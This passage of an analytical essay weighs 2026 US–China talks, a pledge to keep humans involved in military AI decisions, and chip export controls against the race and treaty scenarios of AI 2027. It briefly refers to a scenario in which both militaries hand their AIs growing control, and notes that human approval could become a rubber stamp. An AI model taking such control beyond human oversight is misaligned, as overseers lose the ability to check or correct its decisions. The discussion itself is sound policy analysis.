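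Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. After the meeting, he announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

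The military agreement, if it held, would hinder one step in the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which both armed forces give their AIs increasing control. But a commander could comply with the wording by approving whatever an AI recommended, and neither government could easily check how the other's commanders made their decisions.

The talks between Washington and Beijing give little indication of whether events are heading toward the proposed treaties or a continued race. The two governments have a declaration of sorts and have agreed on an alert channel, which looks like the start of the gradual route to a halt that Scher and colleagues describe. But two governments in deadlock would want the same things, because neither gains from a war that starts by accident. Under MAIM, they would also need a way to explain limited attacks and demands.

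Chip policy is clearer evidence of a race. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *AI 2027*, the leading country also tightens its export controls while its diplomats sketch a treaty. But a president who hoped to negotiate might tighten controls too, and Wiblin argues that stronger controls would improve the American bargaining position.

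Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. A government sprinting towards AGI would presumably take every chip it could get. The low orders fit the view of most observers that Beijing puts wide use of AI ahead of reaching AGI first. They also fit a longer contest in which China wants to stop depending on American suppliers before it speeds up.

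The announced results of the three meetings include no limit on training, chips or research. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the United States accepted a verified limit that reduced its lead, that would be hard to reconcile with the deadlock in *AI 2027* and would be evidence for Plan A or a treaty to halt development. The lack of such a limit in 2026 is much weaker evidence for the deadlock, because the president in Plan A makes his offer only after the 2028 election.
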